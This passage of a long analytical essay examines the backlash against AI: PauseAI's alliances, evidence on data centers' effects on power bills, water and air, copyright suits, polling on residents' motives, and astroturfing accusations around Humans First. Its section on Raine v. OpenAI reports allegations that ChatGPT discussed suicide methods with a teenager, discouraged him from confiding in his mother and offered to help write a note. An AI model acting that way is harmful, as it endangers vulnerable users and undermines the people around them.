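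Ellen also wanted these grants to be unconditional. He explained that safety advocates have ties to wealthy people in technology, and that the leaders of other groups already suspected the advocates of wanting to buy influence. He said one fund had cancelled a promised grant for political reasons it didn't make clear, and that the recipient, who had an excellent network, decided to have nothing more to do with safety advocates.

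### What PauseAI says about its allies

PauseAI is more selective about its allies. Two of its leaders, da Rui and Fournes, explain their approach in a long fundraising appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. (PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership.) They worry that the public will mistake them for opponents of technology in general, and they try to prevent this partly through "explicit non-association with general anti-AI sentiment". They have seen parts of the industry try to portray local opponents of data centers as saboteurs or foreign plants, and they don't want PauseAI to be portrayed the same way. They also refuse to ally with anyone they expect to encourage violence.

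They still start with other people's worries. In 2026 PauseAI ran a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job", which da Rui and Fournes describe as an "accessible entry point" to a conversation about catastrophic risk. The French chapter held demonstrations in three cities and brought in six partner organisations. Job loss is more closely related to that risk than water use is, because more capable models can replace more workers. People can also see from the campaign's title that it is about more than jobs. Whether they feel misled will depend on how soon a volunteer brings up catastrophic risk.

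PauseAI formed its most ambitious alliance for the London march that left Phil Hazelden uneasy. On its event page, PauseAI promised "a range of groups with different concerns and perspectives on AI". Pull the Plug, the main partner, wants citizens' assemblies with legal force to decide how AI develops. Its co-founder Frieda Lurken, who also helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion, told Transformer for its article *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* that people needn't choose between present harms and less likely but very serious future ones. Global Action Plan, which coordinated several protests against British data centers the same weekend, also supported the march.

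Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, told the crowd, "We do not agree on everything," before listing concerns that ranged from safety to art and human dignity. At least one ally adopted PauseAI's demand as her own. A media volunteer for Extinction Rebellion UK, who said she was also there as a mother and a creative worker, wrote afterwards that "we were asking for a pause". She thought she had marched with thousands of people, though even Pull the Plug counted only 500 over the whole day.

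People who attended the march disagree about how plainly PauseAI gave its own reason. Transformer reported that PauseAI's leaders spoke of existential risk. A sympathetic attendee, who was considering a donation, complained in a reply to da Rui and Fournes that a PauseAI representative's speech didn't mention it at all, and had noticed the same omission in campaigns aimed at British members of parliament. There were several speeches, so both accounts may be right. PauseAI's beliefs are easy to find in its published material, but someone who heard only that one speech might not have learned them.

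According to da Rui and Fournes, people who came because of present harms arrived at the idea of a pause "of their own accord" during the assembly that closed the day. The same attendee disputed this, remembering tables of about eight people listing their worries and nobody changing their mind. The organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march began. If the attendee is right, the march drew a larger crowd but won few converts, though the coal plant comparison had implied that such alliances would win converts too. *One year of PauseAI UK* nevertheless calls the day a great success in building coalitions.

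Child safety has come up in a similar way. At Trazzi's "Stop the AI Race" protest in San Francisco in March 2026, several speakers talked about chatbots encouraging teenagers to kill themselves. The organisers' main purpose was still clear from the event's name, and most of the people Understanding AI's reporter spoke to there were worried mainly about AI taking over the world.

In another reply to da Rui and Fournes, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. When someone raises data centers, the volunteers try to stick to the facts and bring the conversation back to extinction. This is close to what Masley would want Helen to do at the permit hearing.

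That estimate also bears on an objection from Anton Leicht, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. He expects a broad movement to be "captured by reductive overtones" and to confuse the policy debate with misguided proposals. PauseAI guards against this mainly by licensing its name, which a national chapter can lose the right to use if it abandons the shared message. The licence gives PauseAI's leaders some control over their own chapters, but none over Pull the Plug or a residents' group fighting a data center.

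Some PauseAI supporters are looking at lawsuits that would not need such allies. After a training conference in Brussels in February 2026, several of them formed a group of volunteer lawyers to explore suing governments for negligence over the risks of AI. The group would be completely open about its motive, but it would have to persuade a judge that the danger is real, a step Ellen's copyright suits were meant to avoid.

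## People who want the harms remedied for their own sake

Most people who bring these complaints want a particular harm remedied and are not trying to slow AI. In August 2026 Geoff Doyle told a gathering in Oneonta, New York, that his electricity bill had risen from $250.13 the previous October to $528.57 in July, and he blamed data centers. More than 700 people in the town had signed a petition for a ban, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Doyle wants a smaller bill, while an author whose book a company copied may want payment or want the company to stop. Parents who believe a chatbot encouraged their child's suicide want the company held responsible.

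*Climate activists take on a new foe* (Yoder, 2026) reports that the climate movement found new energy in local fights against data centers as other climate action stalled. Environmental groups gain members and attention from these fights, but they want what they ask for, which is less pollution.

The moral argument for all these people is that a company that wrongs someone owes that person a remedy, no matter who else is pleased. If a truck driver backs into a shop window, he owes the shopkeeper new glass, even if the neighbour who paid her lawyer would like to see every truck off the road. Someone who calls her lawsuit a pretext may be right about the neighbour's motives, but that doesn't change what the driver owes her.

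This argument requires a real wrong and supports only a remedy that fits it. The shopkeeper can demand a new window, but not a ban on trucks. The case for any remedy therefore depends largely on how large each harm is and where it falls.

### Electricity bills

American electricity was getting more expensive before the AI boom. Heatmap's *Americans Now Blame Data Centers for Their Rising Power Bills* (2026) reports that prices rose 21 percent nationally between November 2020 and November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Utilities were paying to repair an ageing grid and, in the West, to protect against wildfires. The environmental groups that wrote to Congress in December 2025 blamed data centers for most of a similar rise between 2021 and 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the increase before ChatGPT's release.

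A large new customer can even make electricity cheaper for everyone else. Power lines and power stations cost about the same to own however much people use them, so a steady new user spreads the fixed cost over more units. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, by Watten, Bistline and Blanford of EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electric utilities, found that doubling a state's data center capacity lowered household prices by about 3.5 percent in the years from 2015 to 2024. The researchers couldn't simply compare states, because companies may build where power is already cheap, so they used the 1947 plan for the interstate highways. Fibre-optic cable later followed the highways and data centers followed the cable, but the plan shouldn't otherwise affect today's prices once the researchers allow for population and economic activity.

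Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt of the University of Southern California found a small effect in the other direction. When a utility's data center capacity doubled, its household prices were 0.62 percent higher, a difference of less than a dollar a month. The increase appeared mainly at cooperatives and town-owned utilities, with no significant effect at the investor-owned companies that serve 68 percent of customers. Hiatt summarises the work in *Rising Electricity Rates*, a brief from NCEA, a think tank that blames wind and solar power for part of the rise in prices. He concedes there that the figures are correlations and could overstate data centers' effect.

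Other research also suggests that the national effect is small. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a report from the consultancy E3, cites a Georgia Tech paper that found electricity prices rose slightly on average after a county's first data center arrived. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a review from Columbia University, attributes the 2025 jump in prices to various regional causes rather than to rising demand alone. But nearly all of this evidence predates the largest AI data centers. Watten and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for those, especially if turbines and transformers are scarce and new power stations cost more than old ones.

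The clearest exception is the territory of PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions that pay power stations to be available in a future year. If it forecasts more demand than the stations can easily meet, the price jumps. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) records a rise from $28.92 to $269.92 in one year, and the price has stayed above $300 since. Utility Dive (2026) reported that PJM's independent market monitor attributed $6.3 billion of the latest auction's charges, or 38 percent, to data centers.

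The monitor attributed 9 percent of PJM's wholesale price in the first seven months of 2026, or $10.48 per megawatt-hour, to data centers. A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $9 more each month if its supplier passed all of that on. The true figure could be higher, because the monitor counted only the auctions and not any effect on energy or transmission prices. Planned data centers can raise bills in PJM before they are built, although the NCEA brief argues that they can't. The auction price depends partly on demand forecasts, and customers pay for the forecast demand even if some of the buildings open late or never.

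Utility customers also pay to connect data centers to the grid. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found 130 transmission projects in seven PJM states that were approved in 2024 solely to connect private data centers, at a total cost of about $4.3 billion. Utilities recovered more than 95 percent of this from all their customers. This is probably the residents' strongest financial complaint, because the amount is known and a regulator could charge it to the companies that caused it. Indiana passed a law meant to make data centers pay 80 percent of such costs, but a consumer advocate told Fortune (2025) that the first filing under it still left other customers with nearly 40 percent.

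Doyle's complaint may be right, but the two figures from his own bill can't establish that. They are for October and July, when many people run air conditioners, and New York is outside PJM.

Some claims about electricity bills are wrong. One widely repeated claim is that data centers raise bills by 267 percent. Masley traced the figure to a wholesale price at a single point on the grid, near a nuclear plant in New York that had recently closed. CBS News reported it as an increase in consumers' bills, and politicians including Senator Elizabeth Warren repeated the mistake.

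### Water

Nationally, data centers use little water. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that American data centers had consumed about 17 billion gallons on site in the previous year. Americans withdraw roughly 320 billion gallons a day from rivers, lakes and aquifers, so a year of data center cooling equals less than two hours of national withdrawals. This comparison makes data centers' water use look a little smaller than it is, because power stations return much of what they withdraw while cooling towers evaporate most of theirs. The laboratory also estimated that generating electricity for data centers consumed about twelve times as much water as the data centers used on site. Together, the two uses equal around half a percent of what farmers withdraw for irrigation.

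Campaigners often choose the most alarming comparison. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers*, a guide for opponents by a research group critical of the industry, equates one data center's water use with that of a city of 50,000 people. It cites a 2022 article by a company that sells water sensors. Homes in a city that size use roughly 4 or 5 million gallons a day, so about ten such sites would use as much as the laboratory's figure for the whole country, which has thousands of data centers. A very large site with evaporative cooling might use 4 or 5 million gallons a day, but an ordinary one can't.

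None of this helps a farmer whose own aquifer is falling. Water is expensive to move, so rain in another state doesn't relieve a local shortage. The same guide rightly notes that companies promising to be "water positive" often do it by paying for conservation projects somewhere else. The campaigners in Uruguay had a good case against Google, however small its share of the world's water use was.

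Masley's best-known example of a misleading story on this subject is a New York Times article headlined "Their Water Taps Ran Dry When Meta Built Next Door". Most readers would assume that the data center's cooling had emptied the wells. According to Masley, the article was about the data center's construction, and the subtitle mentioned a separate drought in Arizona without giving any numbers. He is right that the article is no evidence about cooling. But if Meta's builders caused a family's well to fail, the family has still suffered a loss, and Meta owes them a working water supply.

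Residents also have a reasonable excuse for getting the numbers wrong. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* notes that estimates of environmental impact vary greatly because companies don't share their data. Developers also often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. A farmer who asks how much water a project will use and gets no answer may understandably assume it will use a lot.

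### The Memphis turbines

Air pollution from a single site can be serious even if the national average is low. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI built a supercomputer near the Boxtown neighborhood and ran it partly on gas turbines, which emit nitrogen oxides that irritate the lungs and help form smog. AI Now Institute, relying on press reports from 2025, counts 35 turbines without pollution controls or adequate permits. Even Masley calls this one of the biggest real problems at any recent data center.

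The company and county officials had treated the turbines as temporary equipment that needed no permit in its first year. In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15 of them. It would be hard to prove that the turbines made a particular resident ill, because a refinery and a power station already pollute the same side of the city. But people shouldn't have to prove such harm before a company follows the permit rules, which exist partly because the proof is so difficult.

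The institute also warns that by 2030 air pollution from American data centers could cause 600,000 additional asthma cases a year and about 1,300 premature deaths. These estimates come from a model and depend heavily on how much of the electricity comes from coal and gas. They are a reason to care about the power supply, but they don't show that a given data center running on ordinary grid power is causing breathing problems for people nearby.

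A local victory may not reduce residents' exposure to pollution either. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved just across the state line to Mississippi, where its exhaust reaches many of the same people. The people of Boxtown would be better off with pollution controls that applied in both states.

### Copied books and a death

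Authors have the best-documented grievance. A writer who finds her novel in a pirate library can feel robbed whatever she thinks about superintelligence. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action brought by three writers, the evidence showed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, held that fair use did not excuse keeping those copies in a permanent library. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion.

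But Alsup also held that training a model on lawfully acquired books was fair use. Two days later Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same court, ruled for Meta, which had also used pirated books. He did so largely because the authors had produced too little evidence of harm to their market. He thought training without permission would be illegal in many other cases. So the common claim that every AI model is stolen goods goes further than either ruling.

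Chatbot injury is harder to judge because the dispute is over what caused a death. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with their son over several months, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help write a note. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but never ended the conversation. They further allege that the company had shortened its safety testing to release the model, GPT-4o, sooner.

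OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer to the suit. It argued that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts before he used it, and that he had violated the terms of use by getting around its safeguards. Both sides' accounts come from their pleadings, not from a court's findings. The chat logs can show what ChatGPT wrote, but they can't by themselves establish whether he would have lived if it had written something else.

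In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which at the time meant more than a million people a week. ChatGPT didn't necessarily make them suicidal, since a service with 800 million users will include many people in despair. But the estimate makes it hard for OpenAI to treat a case like Adam's as a freak event that nobody could have planned for. His parents' claim is about their son, and whether OpenAI owes them anything doesn't depend on whether a safety advocate hopes the case will slow the company down.

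### Whether residents mean what they say

An author who sues over her own book is clearly upset about what happened to it. Residents' motives are harder to judge, because so many of them dislike data centers they have never seen. Fortune (2026) reports that 23 percent of Americans think there might be a data center near their home, including only 8 percent who know for sure. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports an April Pew poll that found living near an existing or planned data center makes little difference to people's views. Some observers conclude that the buildings symbolize something else.

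Vox put this theory in a headline: "Americans don't know how to fight AI. So they're fighting data centers." Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* quotes it approvingly and calls data centers a proxy for AI itself. The reasoning is that a worried person cannot vote on the next model but can go to a zoning meeting, and that a data center is the one part of AI she can picket.

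Masley thinks this is mostly wrong. He notices that everyone sees their own cause in the backlash, whether that is dislike of big technology companies or fear of dangerous AI. He fears dangerous AI himself and would love the backlash to be about that, which makes him suspicious of the idea. He thinks years of alarming news stories about water and power explain the anger well enough.

Heatmap, which covers energy and climate, has asked four times, "Would you support or oppose a data center being built near where you live?" It first tells respondents that data centers power the internet, apps and AI. In August 2025, 43 percent were in support and 42 percent opposed. By February 2026, support had fallen to 28 percent and about half were opposed. In May, among 4,118 registered voters, 71 percent were opposed. In August 2026, among 2,045, 75 percent were opposed, including more than six in ten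 who were strongly opposed. Strong support had fallen from 13 percent to 4 percent in a year.

These numbers show how fast opinion moved, but not why. In May, Heatmap asked what was to blame for higher electricity prices, and more than half of respondents blamed new data centers "a lot", up from 28 percent the previous August. The head of the firm that ran the poll told Pluribus News that the opposition was "mostly about energy costs" (*Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*, 2026). That is plausible, but someone who blames data centers for her bill may oppose one nearby for another reason.

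Gallup, unlike Heatmap, let people write out their reasons. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports two Gallup surveys. In the first, conducted between 2 and 18 March 2026, Gallup asked 1,000 adults whether they would favour or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". Forty-eight percent were strongly opposed and 23 percent somewhat opposed, while 20 percent were somewhat in favour and 7 percent strongly in favour. Only 53 percent opposed a nuclear power plant in their area. In April, Gallup asked 2,054 members of its regular panel to explain their view.

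Half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centers consume, with 18 percent naming water and 18 percent energy. Another 16 percent mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five mentioned traffic, land or the quality of local life, and a similar share mentioned costs, such as higher utility bills. Gallup sorted the answers about AI into two groups, general dislike and specific worries. Masley couldn't tell how much the groups overlapped, so he puts the share of opponents who mentioned AI between 14 and 27 percent. Roughly three quarters or more didn't mention it.

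Opposition was about 20 points higher in Gallup's March poll than in Heatmap's February poll. Support was almost the same in the two polls, at 27 and 28 percent, but Heatmap had many more undecided respondents, and hardly anyone in Gallup's poll gave no opinion. The difference in opposition probably has more to do with people who hadn't made up their minds than with dread of AI, even though Gallup's wording tied the building to AI alone.

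The best test of the proxy theory comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), which compares a survey of 1,320 adult citizens in June and July 2026 with one from February and March. Opposition to local data centers rose from 49 to 61 percent. The share who expected AI to affect the country negatively went from 42 to 39 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. If people opposed data centers only because they feared AI, it would be odd for opposition to rise so quickly when fear of AI didn't.

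The survey also found that 54 percent of people who never use AI expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 percent of the heaviest users. Yet the two groups opposed a local data center at similar rates, 64 percent and 60 percent. If people objected to data centers only because they objected to AI, opposition should have been much lower among the heaviest users.

This doesn't rule out the proxy theory. People may have disliked AI all along but had no outlet for it until data centers made the news, in which case opposition to data centers would rise while the dislike stayed the same. They may also give pollsters the kinds of reasons a zoning board considers because these sound more respectable than vague dread. Masley himself notes that an "AI data center" polls worse than a "traditional data center". He suggests that people may correctly assume the AI kind is bigger, but some may just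 dislike AI. Nearly half of the respondents to Heatmap's May poll were pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives.

Brian Merchant, the technology and labour writer, sees opposition to data centers as part of a larger revolt against Silicon Valley. *With the backlash to data centers, Flock and AI glasses* (Merchant, 2026) groups them with Flock's surveillance cameras and Meta's AI glasses, and recalls that a grand jury declined to indict a man filmed destroying Flock equipment. Merchant regards the industry's talk of a Chinese "psy-op" as denial. Masley's answer to theories like Merchant's is that Americans like most of the companies involved. Only 5 percent strongly disapprove of Google and 8 percent of Amazon, and Amazon's warehouses are among the most popular buildings in the country. Someone who wanted to hurt Amazon would presumably start with a warehouse. But that person may want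 to keep the warehouse because it speeds up their deliveries, and may see no benefit from a data center.

Further evidence favours taking residents at their word. Heatmap reports that support for AI data centers rose when the Rainey Center, a right-leaning think tank, told voters about policies such as a voluntary pledge by technology companies to pay the full cost of connecting their data centers to the grid. The pledge resembles the offer of recycled wastewater to Helen's neighbours. At least some people who say they are worried about the bill become less opposed when somebody offers to pay it. The evidence on water is thinner. Masley cited a survey about recycled water as showing an even larger effect, but retracted the point after a reader noticed that he had misunderstood the figure.

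People have now also voted on projects and rules. In the November 2026 elections, voters rejected new data center construction in 46 of 47 local referenda, according to law professor Aziz Huq in Jacobin's *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* (2026). Places that hold such votes tend to have a fight already under way, so the results aren't representative of the country, but they make it unlikely that people are only complaining to pollsters.

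Most residents probably mean what they say about water, noise and bills, and for a substantial minority AI is probably part of the objection. But many of them are mistaken about water, and Masley thinks that people who understood all the costs and benefits would usually let a data center be built. The benefits are also disputed. AI Now Institute argues that a large facility may employ only a few dozen permanent staff. Good Jobs First, which tracks subsidies, cites official estimates that tax breaks for data centers cost Georgia $2.5 billion in one year and Texas $1 billion. The states may have lost somewhat less than that, because some of those data centers would not have come without the tax breaks. Still, a well-informed resident could consider all this and vote against a data center.

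### Leverage or a substitute

Like residents and safety advocates, some on the American left hope to make use of the backlash. Their aim is to bring AI under democratic control, and they disagree about whether a moratorium helps.

Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* calls for a moratorium on the build-out. It describes farmers, suburban homeowners and teenagers attending the same kinds of meeting, and sees them as the working-class coalition that the left has long wanted. It argues that a moratorium "isn't the end goal" but is the only leverage available to people who want a say over AI, because companies that need to build have a reason to negotiate with whoever can stop them. The AI Now Institute wants a time-limited national halt for similar reasons, so that states and utility regulators can pass protections before construction goes ahead.

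The opposing essay, Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*, calls a moratorium a "massive strategic blunder for the Left". It argues that denying AI electricity copies the tactics of homeowners who block housing, and would probably concentrate wealth further. Companies that already own data centers, for example, could charge more for them if nobody could build new ones. The essay instead favors public oversight of how AI develops.

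*The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), an essay on Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, takes a middle position. It treats the local fights as a beginning and rates their success in America as mixed. It also warns that AI companies would rather argue about how fast they can build than about what their products should do in schools, hospitals and law firms. If so, a campaign that only addresses construction suits those companies fairly well.

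How much leverage a moratorium gives over AI development depends largely on what ends it. Sanders's bill would keep its moratorium in place until legislators pass particular rules, which would give companies a reason to want those rules. New York's pause ends when officials finish a study, so companies can wait it out. The pause may produce better rules on electricity and water, but it gives no one much leverage over how AI develops.

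Huq acknowledges that voters probably see the larger economic danger "only weakly". He wants the left to affirm their fears and supply the diagnosis, starting with state laws that make technology firms bear the social costs of their data centers. Masley had predicted something like this. He thinks a politician could persuade people that the backlash was "always about" some other cause. Huq is open about his aim, but he is asking people worried about their water and their bills to join a fight about capital and labour, much as a safety advocate might ask them to join one about extinction.

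Doyle may not need either of them. Representative Josh Riley, who was at the Oneonta event, introduced a bill the same day that would make data center companies pay for the power stations and lines their facilities need. If it passed and worked, Doyle would have most of what he asked for, and AI training in the data centers could continue.

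## The accusation of astroturfing and what the record shows

Some of the AI industry's political allies think somebody is funding the public anger at AI. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed Americans' distrust of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He meant a few rich donors who fear an AI catastrophe and who, he claimed, had spent $1 billion spreading that fear. Other critics have since said that safety donors recruit people with different complaints, such as conservatives or the neighbours of data centers, to conceal their own role.

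### The case against the donors

Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has mapped hundreds of groups that want advanced AI strictly regulated or halted. Roytburg reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025) that Weiss-Blatt traced much of their money to a small circle of effective altruist donors. She named Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX. Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), gave by far the most.

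The foundation didn't deny funding such work, and told Fortune that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks of AI. But Sacks's argument also depends on the money having caused the distrust. His evidence was a poll in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The two countries differ in too many other ways, including what their newspapers may print, to attribute the gap to one foundation.

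The public's fears also differ from the donors', so if the donors were trying to spread their own fears, they mostly failed. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026).

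Jordan Schachtel, a conservative writer, makes a narrower and better accusation. In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, he starts from the fact that many conservatives distrust effective altruists and conservatives now run Washington. He infers that the movement needed a group that didn't look like its own, and thinks it built one called Humans First. He also thinks the group's true purpose is to censor what AI systems may say, though he quotes no proposal from the group to do so. Schachtel is a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group that promotes the Trump administration's approach to AI.

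The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, believes effective altruists routinely hire enough Republicans to look bipartisan while Democrats keep control of the money and the policy. It counted $5.9 billion in spending by the movement over six years and half a dozen Republican-connected lobbyists and firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). The total includes nonprofit grants and left-of-center causes in general, so it is a poor measure of spending on AI. Industry super PACs, election funds that can raise and spend unlimited sums, also allege a commercial motive, accusing the "doomers" of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic, in which Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors.

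Some of these accusations rely on little more than who knows whom. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, examines an open letter from July 2026 in which 1,300 employees of American AI companies asked the government to slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits helped organise it, and Wang links them to effective altruism through their funders and their leaders' careers and donations. One leader, for example, has had an account on the movement's online forum since 2015 and spoke at one of its conferences in 2016. But safety advocates can be expected to know one another, and the letter openly called for a slowdown, so no one was using another cause to hide that aim.

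By September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism too. The administration's critics called this a distraction from growing public concern about AI (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*).

### Humans First

Humans First is the accusers' best evidence. The fullest history of the group is Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, which discloses that Transformer's primary funder is Coefficient Giving. By early 2024, the same foundation had given more than $10.5 million to the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that set up Humans First. Despite this potential conflict of interest, Transformer published several details that help the accusers. NBC News had already reported the main financial link in *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

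The idea was at least partly Joe Allen's. Allen, a former concert rigger, wrote about technology and became an editor on *War Room*, a show hosted by Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. He objects to transhumanism, the belief that technology can take people beyond human limits, and by May 2025 he had summed up his views as "Humans First". He thought the safety advocates' warnings, even if exaggerated, were compelling enough to start a popular movement, though he has never expected AI to ruin humanity himself. In 2025 he met Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety, and by his account they began discussing a new group that summer.

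In January 2026 Zhang and a colleague at the center, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated what became Humans First in California. It was meant to be nonpartisan, with a left and a right coalition. Members of the center asked people in AI safety who could lead the conservative half. One of the people they asked was Brendan Steinhauser, a former organiser in the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009. He suggested Amy Kremer, who had arranged some of the Tea Party's first protests and founded several pro-Trump groups. She had also helped obtain the permit for the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. This search supports Schachtel's accusation better than most of what he published, because it shows a safety organisation looking for a conservative messenger.

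The group launched publicly in March. Nearly 75 people, from Trump supporters to environmentalists, came to a meeting in a Manhattan church that month. Spitfire News reported that the organisers had picked the district because AI companies were spending millions there to defeat Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who wants to regulate them. The main campaign then was to get politicians to refuse money from AI companies and their investors. Data centers came up mostly because some neighbours wondered about their electricity bills.

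Half an hour into the meeting, Sacks shared Schachtel's article on X and called the group "a censorship power play". His post drew more than 21 million views. Elon Musk shared it too and called the article "troubling".

Within days of the attack, Jeremy Ornstein, one of the organisers, told NBC News that the center had incubated Humans First and given it an initial loan, which the group would repay out of donations. According to Schachtel, visitors to the group's website would not have learned of this connection, because the site promised a movement of "everyday people" and left out the founders. In the summer Kremer told Transformer that the group had not yet repaid any of the loan. She declined to give the amount, which nobody has published. Humans First did not answer when Transformer asked whether it had other funders.

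The people involved deny the charge, though their denials cover different parts of it. Allen said, "I have not been head-hunted and stooged." The center wrote that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better", which distances it from the movement but doesn't address who founded Humans First. Kremer said of Moskovitz, "We have not taken any money from him." She added that he had not given to the center for several years and that Humans First was already separate when she joined. All of this may be true, but the center is a safety organisation whoever its donors are, and a loan the group never repaid would amount to a gift.

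In April, a month after the New York meeting, Humans First relaunched as a purely conservative organisation chaired by Kremer. She told the Washington Examiner that the left and the right operate too differently to share one group. Transformer concluded that the attacks had also played a significant role, since the president listened to critics such as Sacks. Allen left because he had wanted a nonpartisan group. The left coalition began to split off, and its leader, Alexander McCoy, also left.

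By the summer, the center had helped create a real conservative organisation, even if it had wanted a conservative disguise in March. Several of the new staff and advisers had worked for Trump's campaigns or in his first administration. Kremer said she had not heard of effective altruism until a couple of months earlier. She said she was drawn in by the growing number of stories about chatbots manipulating children or helping adults to kill themselves.

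The relaunch did not satisfy the industry's allies. In May, Nathan Leamer compared Kremer to the general who led the storming of the Bastille. Leamer helps run the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The same month, Humans First published a letter in which more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, urged the president to have the most powerful new models examined and approved before release. Safety advocates have long wanted something like this, and the signatories asked for it without mentioning water or electricity bills.

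### The turn to data centers

In June Humans First announced a national day of protest against data centers for 18 July, with rallies planned in at least 13 places. According to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers*, Kremer's statement opposed both the buildings and "the dangerous AI systems being built within them". The website for the rallies, however, listed secrecy, water, air pollution, national security, energy, land and noise. Someone who read only that website would have thought this was an ordinary campaign about land and utilities. Humans First's own data center page, *Big Tech is building in your backyard. You weren't asked*, lists seven risks of AI, with existential risk last.

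Humans First also writes on that page, "We do not support a national data center moratorium." Masley thinks a national halt is the only data center policy that might slow frontier AI much. If the center were secretly using Humans First to slow AI, it would be odd for the group to reject the strongest measure available. The group's reason could be political, though, since Trump supports data center construction and Kremer wants to keep her standing with him.

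A Transformer reporter attended one of the July protests, in Kenilworth, New Jersey. More than 30 people stood in wildfire smoke and then heavy rain to oppose a data center planned by CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Renee Spaziani, who helped organise the protest, had seen an advertisement on Facebook. Transformer found no sign that Humans First had paid for an advertisement, only posts inviting local groups to sign up. Residents had already been fighting the project at council meetings.

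None of the protesters who spoke to Transformer seemed to know much about Humans First beyond its name. Some progressives had emailed Spaziani beforehand because the group's conservative ties worried them, and she had dismissed their concerns. She learned of Kremer's part in the January 6 rally from a journalist on the day of the protest. If she didn't know that, she probably didn't know about a loan from a safety nonprofit. Her objection to the CoreWeave building didn't come from Humans First. Logan Dobson, of the consulting firm Targeted Victory, claimed, apparently wrongly, that protesters in one of the group's photographs were AI-generated.

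In Helen's terms, Spaziani is one of the farmers, and she had not asked who was helping with the lawyer. Humans First set a date and provided some publicity, and the residents made up the crowd. The word "astroturfing" fits this July protest much less well than it fits the early organisation, which came close to it by presenting itself as a citizens' movement while its website left out the safety group that had founded and financed it.

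### Safety money in other campaigns

Stronger evidence of a pattern than this one case would be safety donors paying for a town's water campaign, an author's copyright suit or a bereaved family's case against a chatbot company. Schachtel names no such payment. There seems to be no public record of a safety funder behind the writers' suit against Anthropic or the Raines' suit against OpenAI. Funding the writers' suit would have been strange for the network the super PACs describe, since the suit cost Anthropic, the supposed beneficiary, $1.5 billion. No known AI safety group signed the environmental groups' letter of December 2025.

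Safety organisations do spend money on publicity, mostly about AI itself. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Future of Life Institute, a safety nonprofit, has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month on such work. ControlAI, a British group, paid for a YouTube collaboration that got 1.6 million views, while all the videos on its own channel had drawn about 8,000. Another programme supported online creators for eight weeks on condition that 60 percent of their work was about AI's effects on society. Some of the resulting videos are about jobs or how fast models improve, and do not mention extinction. Viewers might not realise how afraid the sponsor is, but they would know that the video was about AI.

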